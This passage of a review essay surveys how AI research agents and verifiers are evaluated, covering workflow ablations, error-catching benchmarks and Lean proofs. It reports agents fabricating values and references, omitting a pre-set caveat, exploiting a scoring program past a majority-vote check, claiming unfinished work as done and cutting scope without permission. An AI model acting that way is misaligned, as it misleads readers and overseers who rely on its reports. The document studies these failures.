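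In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, removing both features added 50 percentage points to the failure rate, more than the 40 points from adding up the separate removals. This suggests that the features partly substitute for each other, although the researchers cautiously read it as a sign that they are complements. Gates cut failures by 25 points without fixed code but by only 15 points with it. In proportional terms, gates did slightly better with fixed code, removing 43% of failures instead of 36%. The 10-point difference between the gates' two effects amounts to two runs in a cell of 20, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

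In one case, the system proposed comparing rural and urban residents in China before and after a rural health insurance scheme began, to test whether the scheme reduced inflammation. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. Fixed code tested the assumption on data from before the scheme and rejected it (p < 0.001).

The fixed code had found the error, but the model's early drafts played down this result and treated analyses of a restricted sample as possible repairs. Later rounds of review described the problem as serious enough to block publication, and the person at the final gate refused to approve the study. A rule that halted any study that failed the test would have stopped this one without a person having to intervene.

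In another case, no simple test was available. The system was studying whether health insurance increased older people's use of outpatient care. People often joined the insurance when they retired, and poor health can prompt retirement. The system used an advanced machine-learning method that could not separate the effect of insurance from the effects of retirement and poor health. After review, the paper described an association instead of a causal effect.

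### The production model and its prediction

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with the economic model introduced earlier, in which a researcher divides effort between a gate and general oversight. If the gate gets a share λ, the quality of the work is

Q = B × exp(ψ_Z(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ · n · e^(−ψ_A · λ))

where B is the quality of the best candidate before oversight, and n (the number of candidates), χ (how tightly they cluster) and ψ_A and ψ_Z (the productivity of the gate and of oversight) are as before. The last factor represents a coordination burden that grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with effort at the gate. When a gate is worthwhile, the best share is

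λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ · n · ψ_A / ψ_Z)

For instance, with χ = 2, n = 5, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2, the researcher should spend 75% of the effort at the gate. With ten candidates, the share rises to 92%. The experiment did not measure or vary any of these quantities. The model is also built on the assumption that gates reduce the burden, so it is not evidence that they do.

The experiment is relevant to a different prediction, that the workflow should help most with data unlike the model's training text. Zhu and colleagues roughly measured how familiar each dataset would be to the model by counting how often its name appeared in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

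| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, unconstrained | Failures, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% |

As predicted, the gap was largest for the historical registers, at 72 points compared with 51 for the other three datasets together. That 21-point difference has a standard error of about 12, so it could be chance. Among the other three, the least familiar dataset had the smallest gap. The theory doesn't strictly require the gap to grow steadily as datasets become less familiar. If a dataset were so unfamiliar that most studies failed even with gates, the gap would shrink again.

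Zhu and colleagues conclude that workflow design can reduce failures without relying on "better models alone". Their results support this for one model on four datasets. But the experiment didn't test a stronger model or better prompts, so it can't show whether either would have reduced failures more. Zhu and colleagues also caution that other models would fail at different rates, and that a study can meet all three of their criteria without being replicable.

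### Removing one check at a time

Human involvement seems to help most when the person contributes information. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-codex write papers on ten machine-learning topics under seven levels of human involvement. Without people, it produced a paper that scored at least 5 out of 10 for quality on two topics. Requiring human approval at three fixed gates raised this to five topics, as did requiring it at every stage. Human guidance at six selected points raised it to seven. The published acceptance rates, which range from 25% to 87.5%, leave out topics without a valid paper. The quality scores don't measure whether a paper's claims are true.

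The same study shows that fabrication can raise a quality score. The full system keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, and software rejects any paper whose main results contain a number missing from the registry. When the researchers removed this check, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had measured. The check had therefore lowered the number of accepted papers without lowering the number free of fabricated values.

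The registry could confirm that a number came from the logs, but not that it answered the research question. In one run, the paper compared eight ways of testing a statistical model on held-out data, and a fault made all eight report a bias of exactly zero. The paper passed because the zeros were in the logs. In the run with human guidance, the person asked whether the methods produced different results at all, and the final paper reported real differences.

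*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes similar problems in five autonomous studies. A reviewer reran every first draft and reproduced all the reported numbers, but the main criticisms were about what the numbers meant. In one study, scrambled data produced effects as large as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its conclusion if this happened, but it left the rule out of its abstract. Writing such a rule in advance does little to separate checking from generation if the agent generating the work can ignore it.

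In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer of checking adds. They planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and had the same model write papers under four arrangements.

| Checks in use | Planted claims detected | Added cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 36 (14%) | – |
| Gates | 25 of 36 (69%) | $5.30 |
| Gates and self-review | 29 of 36 (81%) | $0.60 |
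| Gates, self-review and adversarial review | 33 of 36 (92%) | $1.60 |

The gates combined fixed code with judgments by the model, so the table doesn't show how much a purely deterministic check would catch. Self-review ran after the gates, so it could find only the 11 claims they had missed, and it might have looked more useful if it had come first. In adversarial review, the model examined the paper in several isolated passes and then tried to refute its own criticisms. Human raters confirmed 74% of the problems it raised. Qian and colleagues don't report how many correct claims the gates removed, so readers can't work out the yield.

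Checks on numbers may contribute less than checks on method. *Beyond Execution* (2026) presents a framework for auditing AI-run experiments. Removing its numerical check lowered the overall score by only 0.7 points, while removing its check that the code had the intended structure lowered it by 1.6. The most important layer checked whether the agent had quietly changed the dataset or the evaluation, since such a change can still produce plausible numbers.

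### Five research systems on one model

*ScientistOne* compares whole systems instead of removing parts from one. Researchers at Google ran five systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro on five computer-systems problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud regions. Each system wrote three papers per problem, for a total of 75.

Google's own system, also called ScientistOne, builds what the paper calls a chain of evidence:

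1. It takes references from a scholarly database and reads up to 100 full papers on the topic.
2. Before drafting, it writes an outline in which each factual claim has a tag that identifies its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log.
3. Fixed code confirms that the tagged evidence exists and that the reported score matches the selected run. The model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims.
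4. After the system has drafted the paper, a claim verifier compares each claim with its evidence again, because rewording and rounding can introduce new errors.
5. The model corrects or removes claims that fail, and the system releases the paper only when no serious violation remains.

The researchers then audited all 75 papers. They reran the submitted code, searched for each reference in scholarly databases, and had a model judge whether the paper described the same method as the code. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depended on hardware speed.

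| System | Scores that matched a rerun | References that don't exist | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

The references give the clearest evidence that the workflow matters. The same model invented about a fifth of the references in DeepScientist, which relied on the model's memory, and none in the two systems that took every reference from a database. All three of AutoResearchClaw's invented references came from one wrong entry in a hand-compiled list. The system's fixed code copied that entry into three papers.

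Other failures also came from how information moved through a system. AI Scientist-v2 gave its writing model results from every stage, and the model sometimes reported the best score instead of the final code's score. One paper reported 25.39 when the selected solution had scored 22.79. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that wrote the paper couldn't see how the code worked, so it made up descriptions of the method. The system's registry of values didn't prevent this. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1 because it substituted a different quantity that the program had computed.

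Systems that solved the problems well did not always write accurate papers. DeepScientist and ScientistOne both beat the published human results on all five problems, but one had the highest rate of invented references and the other had none.

The comparison is an imperfect test of verification because the systems differ in many ways besides their checks. The team that built ScientistOne also designed the audit, which measures the properties ScientistOne aims for. The same team adapted the rival systems to problems they were not designed for. This mismatch left extra tuning code in many of AI Scientist-v2's submissions, so its method score is not comparable with the others.

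The audit also missed an error in ScientistOne's own work. On a problem about ordering the columns of a table, one of its solutions exploited the scoring program by reordering columns in a way the program didn't detect. Only one of five model verdicts flagged this, so the majority vote cleared the paper, and the audit recorded no rule violations for ScientistOne. Two rival systems, which used the same model in different workflows, produced solutions with the same exploit, and the vote caught only one of them.

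For ScientistOne alone, the researchers also checked whether each number was within 5% of the value on the log line named in its tag. Of 639 numbers, 627 were. That is a much higher rate than the deterministic checker in the previous section achieved on other agents' papers, probably because recording a number's origin during writing is easier than reconstructing it afterwards. But the test only compares values, so a number tagged with the wrong run could pass. The checks on references have a similar limit, since a cited paper may exist but not support the claim.

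### Varying the model and the workflow together

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about workflows. They did more than 25,000 runs of three models in two harnesses, on tasks from eight scientific domains. In a statistical model of task success, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, while the choice of harness accounted for 1.5%.

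These percentages depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two harnesses differed mainly in how the model called its tools, and neither required a separate verifier or a person to approve the model's answer. The result shows that rearranging prompts and tool calls does little for a weak model. It doesn't support the broader claim by Ríos-García and colleagues that work on harnesses can't repair unreliable reasoning, because a harness may withhold a badly reasoned answer without improving the reasoning.

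A decisive experiment would test every combination of model generation, prompt and type of verifier. It might use three successive models from one developer, a basic and a carefully written prompt, and five verification conditions (none, self-review, another company's model, fixed code and a person). Every combination must run in the same harness. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing published research, instead tests two OpenAI models in OpenAI's harness and eight other models in Anthropic's, so a difference between an OpenAI model and one of the others could come from either the model or the harness.

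The condition without a verifier should get as much computation as the others, which it could use for longer reasoning or another attempt. In every condition, the generator should also be allowed to decline to release a study, an option it lacked in Zhu and colleagues' unconstrained workflow. The key result would be whether work done without a verifier became as reliable as verified work with the newest models.

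Such an experiment would need about 660 studies in each of the four cells, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction like the one in Zhu and colleagues' ablation. At their cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per run, the computation would cost at most about $4,000. But if three experts judged each study, they would need to make almost 8,000 assessments. Model judges would be cheaper, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that changing the judge can double the pass rate. Experts would therefore need to grade at least a random sample, without seeing any gate records.

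Researchers should grade withheld studies as well as released ones. They could then report how many studies were sound before checking, and what share of the sound studies and of the flawed ones each verifier passed. They should also count abandoned attempts. Spark-to-Paper, for example, drops an idea after seven unsuccessful rounds and starts another, so counting only its finished papers would make it look more productive than it is.

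*FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in research papers, shows why yield and reliability should be considered together. Removing its check on experimental design raised its coverage of claims to 80.2%, but it also raised the rate at which the system wrongly marked claims as supported, from 6.8% to 12.7%.

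## Benchmarks that keep the task and change the model

The workflow experiments mostly used a single model, so they can't show how much a better model would have achieved with the same workflow. Benchmarks can measure this because researchers give the same task to successive models. The largest gains so far have been in checking research papers. Models have also become better at writing papers whose claims match the evidence, but only the newest ones do so with any regularity.

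### Catching known errors

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers evaluating policies around the world. Paying experts to read them all would have cost too much, so they wanted a model to check them, but first they had to find out how many errors it would catch.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began by writing a codebook, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which sorts possible errors in policy evaluations into defined types. They then had verifiers look for known errors in papers and measured recall. The scores cover only errors that the codebook defines, and they don't claim that it is complete. They expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The current results use version 0.92 of the codebook and cover 80 verifier configurations.

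The table shows the recall of the best verifiers at three dates. The last column applies the reliability formula, assuming that 60% of the generator's papers are sound and that the verifier passes 95% of the sound ones.

| Date | Recall | Errors missed | Reliability of released papers (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 30% | 70% | 67% |
| February 2026 | about 83% | 17% | 90% |
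| July 2026 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

In early 2025, the check would have been barely better than releasing every paper, but by July 2026 it would have removed nearly all the unsound ones. The best verifier was Codex 5.6 Sol, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in the company's Codex harness. The verifiers can differ in their harnesses as well as their models, so some of the gain may come from better software around the model, but a rise this large is strong evidence that better models make better verifiers.

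This benchmark is also evidence for separating verification from generation, because its models read finished papers as a separate step and all of the benefit comes from that step. The result supports the prediction that a language model will be a good enough verifier, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a generator could do without one.

Checking has also become much cheaper. The price of the cheapest verifier with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and that of the cheapest with 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combining several models, mostly open-weight ones, was very cost-effective. At these rates, a check that was too expensive to run on every draft can become routine within a year.

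### What the 99% leaves out

The 99% figure is for papers with a single known error. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have tested this on only 18 configurations, which don't include all the newest models. Real papers tend to have many faults. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, a review by AI models and a person flagged 4,158 issues in 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted, although only one paper in ten had a grave error.

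The fall in recall matters more when flagged papers are repaired and published than when they are withheld. Suppose a paper has two errors and the verifier has an independent 80% chance of catching each. If any flagged paper is withheld, catching either error is enough, and the verifier does that 96% of the time. If the paper is published once the flagged errors are repaired, the verifier has to catch both, which happens only 64% of the time.

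Precision is a larger gap because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it with an earlier verifier, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The 95% pass rate for sound papers in the table above is therefore an assumption, and a verifier could reach 99% recall partly by raising more objections.

The verifiers' confidence scores are also too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers need a human reader. A person who read only the papers with low confidence scores would miss some errors, because the verifiers pass flawed papers with high confidence.

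### Harder errors and missing information

Similar models look less impressive on a second benchmark. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, 10 in each, using a list of 62 types of error. The models caught the first set so easily that the test couldn't distinguish one model from another. Litvak then made the errors subtler, often by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

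The table shows some of the results. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services.

| System | Tested in 2026 | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 60 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
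| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

The newer OpenAI model did better than its predecessor, while the newer Claude Opus did slightly worse. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. Opus 4.8 made fewer comments than Opus 4.6, and 23% of Opus 4.8's comments matched a planted error, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning. The original papers also contained uncatalogued errors, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be right.

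In February 2026, the best verifier on CRED caught about 83% of the errors, but in March the best one on Litvak's papers caught only 60%, so the age of the models doesn't explain the gap. Litvak put ten errors in each paper and kept making them harder until the models missed many of them. Recall on planted errors therefore depends heavily on who plants them, and neither figure is an estimate of how many naturally occurring errors a model would catch.

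Litvak's results also show how much verifiers overlap. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from combining different systems. However, if the systems in the table had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all of them. Seven of the 100 did, and all seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that the authors had registered their plan in advance and reported every measure they took, and no system pointed out that the authors might have left something out.

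Giving reviewers the registered plan and the full dataset may be a better remedy for such gaps than having them read the paper more carefully. A fairly weak model might notice a missing measure by comparing the plan and data with the paper, but Litvak's systems had only the edited paper.

The scores depend partly on a language model that labeled each comment as matching a planted error or not. Litvak checked only some of these labels by hand.

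*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used the same method on papers from several fields. Litvak gives its best recall as 71.6%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's on the psychology papers. The paper also compared a harness designed for reviewing with a single plain request to the same models. The harness found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but recall on small changes to mathematical symbols rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. The gain on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments is about as large as the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Litvak's table, so at this stage a developer could gain about as much from a better review procedure as from the next model.

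The same benchmark shows why recall alone can underrate a reviewer. Two of the systems it tested make only 5 to 10 high-priority comments per paper, so they can't catch every planted error, but an author may find their reviews more useful.

### The price of a suspicious verifier

Measuring false alarms requires material known to be clean. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects in scientific code and 69 changes with none. The defects included a flipped sign and a confusion of degrees with radians. Earlier checks stopped 18 of them, and the other 47 went to a reviewing model, which could reject a change before it entered the project.

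The researchers tried several models as the reviewer. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the 99% result on CRED, had the highest figures for both, catching 46 defects (98%) and rejecting 40 clean changes (58%).

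Suppose that 60% of an agent's changes are sound. A reviewer with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would release only 26% of all changes, and 97% of those would be sound. A reviewer that caught 31 defects and never rejected a clean change would release 74%, and 82% of those would be sound. The stricter reviewer is clearly better if the agent can revise a rejected change with little effort, but it may not be if every rejection takes up an expert's afternoon.

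The 58% probably overstates the problem, because most objections to the clean changes identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests. It still suggests that recent models achieve very high recall partly by objecting more readily. Nobody can tell how far this applies to CRED until someone measures recall and precision on the same model.

### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark that avoids the problem of artificial errors by using real ones from published research. Reviewers missed these errors, which the papers' authors later acknowledged or which led to a retraction notice.

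Their answer key is less complete than one for planted errors. A paper may contain a second mistake that its author never admitted, and a model that finds it gets no credit. An author's note may also mention only some of the results that an error affects. A model can also get undeserved credit by naming the right theorem but giving an irrelevant reason for doubting it. The researchers recommend that an expert check the models' flags as well.

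SPOT is also fairly small, because its makers required errors they could confirm, papers they had the right to use and material that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The last requirement gets harder to meet over time, because once a retraction notice is public, a newer model may have been trained on it, and its recall on that paper would then partly measure memory.

SPOT dates from May 2025, so it tested older models, from a time when the best recall on CRED was far below today's. Its method is still more relevant than CRED's to the prediction that models will replace expert readers, because that prediction concerns errors that nobody planted. Running the newest verifiers on recently retracted papers, with experts grading every error they flag, would show whether 99% recall on planted errors carries over to real ones.

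### Knowledge across model generations

Generators have improved less uniformly than verifiers. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, repeating every question ten times. The free version answered 76.5% of the questions correctly in 2024, when it used GPT-3.5, and 80% of the same questions in 2025, when it used GPT-5 mini.

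Even those scores overstate the models' ability. ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the hypotheses that research had not supported, so a verifier with this record would accept about 84% of false claims. Its overall accuracy could be 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were true, in which case answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. (If the 16.4% comes from the 2024 test, the minimum is 72%.)

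ChatGPT's answers also varied across the ten repetitions. It was consistently right about only 73% of the hypotheses, and for several it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

The experiment used small, free models, so it doesn't show what the strongest models of 2025 or 2026 could do. Its questions were also about findings in particular papers, and scale should help least with facts of that kind. A tool that searches the journals might help more than a larger model would.

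### Measuring the model's share

On tasks that involve more than recalling facts, as most research tasks do, Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the models' reasoning ability and very little to the harness. The meaning of that figure depends on how they measured reasoning ability.

For each of the eight domains, experts wrote one set of questions about facts and another about the inferences that the tasks require. The researchers then estimated each model's ability with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

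1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A second statistical model used these abilities to predict success on the tasks themselves, along with the domain, the breadth of the problem, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. The domain and breadth accounted for 30.1% of the explained variance, and the length of the descriptions for 0.1%.

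The researchers treat the 41.4% as the effect of the underlying model. But they estimated ability separately for each model in each domain, so some of that share may reflect differences between domains. A simpler comparison in the same study supports their main point, since the gap between the best and worst model was larger than the gap between the two harnesses in nearly every domain.

The study also examined how the agents reached their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of a run as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. Its labels agreed with those of human experts about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 runs. In 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

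Stronger models gathered more evidence and carried out procedures more accurately, but their reasoning followed much the same pattern. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process that produced such an agent's results can't justify them, even when the results are correct.

This process is less closely linked to wrong answers than that conclusion suggests. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that follow a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. They also did best on these tasks, where ignoring a result does little harm if the next step would be the same anyway. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution, they ignored evidence less often (60%) but failed more.

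Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better context could make up for a weak model. They gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run, including its tool calls and results, and let them continue. In one task with a set procedure, one or two steps improved the success rate. In chemical synthesis planning and the hypothesis-based tasks, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. No ordinary prompt gives a model that much help, so this is evidence against relying on better instructions for the harder tasks.

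The models tested on this benchmark are no longer the strongest. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents built on reasoning models have not yet been tested on it. A more recent benchmark has tested much stronger models, all at their highest reasoning settings, on complete research projects.

### Nine agents on 15 open problems

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all of the scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. The 15 problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had internet access and no time limit. It had to submit a new paper with its code and logs.

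The problems had no known answers to grade papers against, so each scientist specified conditions that an acceptable paper had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into detailed questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the questions and the task descriptions. The questions form two rubrics. One covers integrity, such as whether every number can be traced to a log. The other covers the required files and the scientific goals. The agents knew all the conditions from the start.

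GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if it passed at least three of the four gradings. The table shows the results for all 135 submissions.

| Agent's model | Integrity questions passed | Papers passing every integrity question (of 15) | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence (of 15) | Questions on files and science passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
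| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 12 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 14 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 13 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 5 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 3 | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 0 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 13 | 51.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 14 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 11 | 44.3% |

No paper met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 papers. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Misattributed numbers, which the earlier study of these agents' papers traced to their files, are one way a reported result can contradict the evidence.

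The four Claude models shared one harness and the two GPT models shared another, so comparing models from the same developer comes close to testing the model alone. Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientific conditions than Opus 4.8 but did no better on integrity. Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5 on both. Astra passed every integrity question on five more papers than GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 15 problems, a difference of that size could be due to chance, but Astra also did better on the individual questions.

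The results are good evidence for scale, because 73% of Astra's papers passed on integrity with no separate verifier to block a submission before it reached the grader. But integrity in this sense is only part of being right, since a paper can report its logs faithfully and still draw the wrong conclusion from a poor experiment. Only one of Astra's papers both passed on integrity and contained everything the task required, and none met all of the scientist's goals. In the gated workflow that Zhu and colleagues tested, at most 80% of released studies were free of critical failures, but the model was much weaker and the tasks were different.

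Requiring a paper to pass every question exaggerates the gaps between agents. On a hypothetical rubric of 20 independent questions, an agent with a 97.8% chance of passing each question would pass all of them 64% of the time. An agent with a 90.4% chance would do so 13% of the time, and one with a 65% chance almost never would. The strict standard makes sense for published papers, because a single false result can mislead readers, but it is less suited to measuring how quickly models are improving. Lee and colleagues also report how many papers passed at least 90% of the integrity questions. By this measure, Astra had 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 had 9 each, but the other six agents still had none.

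### Astra as contestant and judge

Astra had the best results in a contest that it graded. To check its grading, Lee and colleagues had the original scientists each criticise three anonymous papers written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It agreed with 83% of the criticisms about major weaknesses that the rubrics covered, and with 64% of those about scientific quality and impact.

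This check began with the experts' criticisms, so a judge that was too harsh could also have done well. It also included no papers by Astra, so it can't show whether Astra was lenient towards its own work. The regrading by Claude Opus 5.5 described earlier makes it unlikely that favouritism explains the lead of OpenAI's agents, but it doesn't show how many of Astra's papers deserved to pass.

Lee and colleagues chose Astra as the judge partly for its consistency. When each model graded the same 52 submissions four times, Astra gave 87% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 58% for Opus 5.5. The researchers acknowledge that a judge can be consistently wrong.

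### Deciding when the work is finished

The agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so the researchers relaunched them up to five times. At each relaunch, the agent reviewed its own files, and the process ended if it judged the work finished. Nothing outside the agent told it what was missing.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see how well this worked. In 58 of them, the agent judged its own work too leniently, treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but described the shortfall or worked around it instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

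Longer runs didn't score noticeably higher. The researchers compared pairs of submissions by the same agent, using a measure that is 1 if the longer run always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower. It came to −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the other conditions, neither distinguishable from zero. Harder problems may take longer and also lead to worse papers, which could hide some benefit from the extra time. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an agent will correct its errors if it keeps working.

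Some failures came from applying good scientific practice to the wrong goal. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the model reported that it had also missed its data-efficiency target and done worse on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper around these results and confirmed that its records were complete, which had no bearing on whether the method worked. Reporting a negative result is honest, and the researchers object only to the decision to stop pursuing the original goal.

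Claude Fable 5 made a different mistake. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a deterministic check that every experiment had run, using the list in the launch program instead of the original plan. The check correctly counted 41 of 41 launched runs as complete, but it missed four planned experiments that had never started. In its later reviews, the agent relied on this count and never compared it with the plan.

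## Mathematics, where a proof can be checked by machine

The completion check that Claude Fable 5 wrote was only as good as the list it worked from. Mathematics has a much stronger check in proof assistants such as Lean, so it is where external verification should have the best chance of making AI-written research reliable. Verification has largely succeeded for the deductions, but a formal statement may not mean what its writer intended, and there are many proofs that nobody has formalised.

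### How a proof assistant works

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A paired with a proof of B and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small program, uses fixed rules to work out the function's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

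The kernel checks an expression in the same way whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it. An error by any of them can at worst produce an expression that the kernel rejects. To trust the deduction, a reader therefore has to trust only the kernel and the axioms, which are the statements that the proof assumes. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean reports any proof that depends on it.

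What the kernel can't judge is whether the statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One way to write it in Lean is

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

In words, for every number n there is a number p such that p is larger than n and both p and p + 2 are prime. Suppose a careless translator replaces the first "and" (∧) with "implies" (→):

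`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

This version has a one-line proof:

`fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩`

The proof uses p = 0 for every n. The statement then requires p and p + 2 to be prime only if 0 is larger than n, which never happens, so the statement holds and the proof doesn't have to find any primes. The proof has no gaps and needs no unusual axioms, and a second kernel would accept it too.

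### Three meanings of "verified"

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that the word "verified" tends to run together:

1. Does each step of the proof follow from the previous ones? They call this derivational validity.
2. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal question? This is representational fidelity.
3. Is the result new, and does it matter? This is epistemic significance.

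The kernel answers only the first question. The false twin prime theorem passes on the first and fails on the second.

Careful people make such mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi cite the Flyspeck project, which formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The argument bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c could differ between packings, but the intended statement needs a single c that works for every packing. The two versions differ only in the order of two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").

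A claim made in October 2025 failed on the third question. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

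Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical check would require someone to write the question formally first, and the same doubt would then apply to that new version. At some point, someone has to judge that a formal statement captures the meaning of the informal question.

This shows that no proof can establish fidelity, but not that the judge has to be human. A language model can also compare a statement with a question, and researchers can measure how often it wrongly passes a statement, as they can for a person. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into Lean, relies on human audit for the more practical reason that models reviewing a statement may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it.

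How often translations go wrong depends heavily on the system and the material. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 314 generated statements that a system had proved in Lean. About 74% were true and non-trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. Many of the others asserted a true side-fact, or merely that something equals itself. The 43% figure was extrapolated from 45 examples that one person checked. By contrast, the human audit for *M2F* covered every textbook statement used as a proof target and found none that needed changing, although the researchers kept no record of individual verdicts.

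### One result and nine readers

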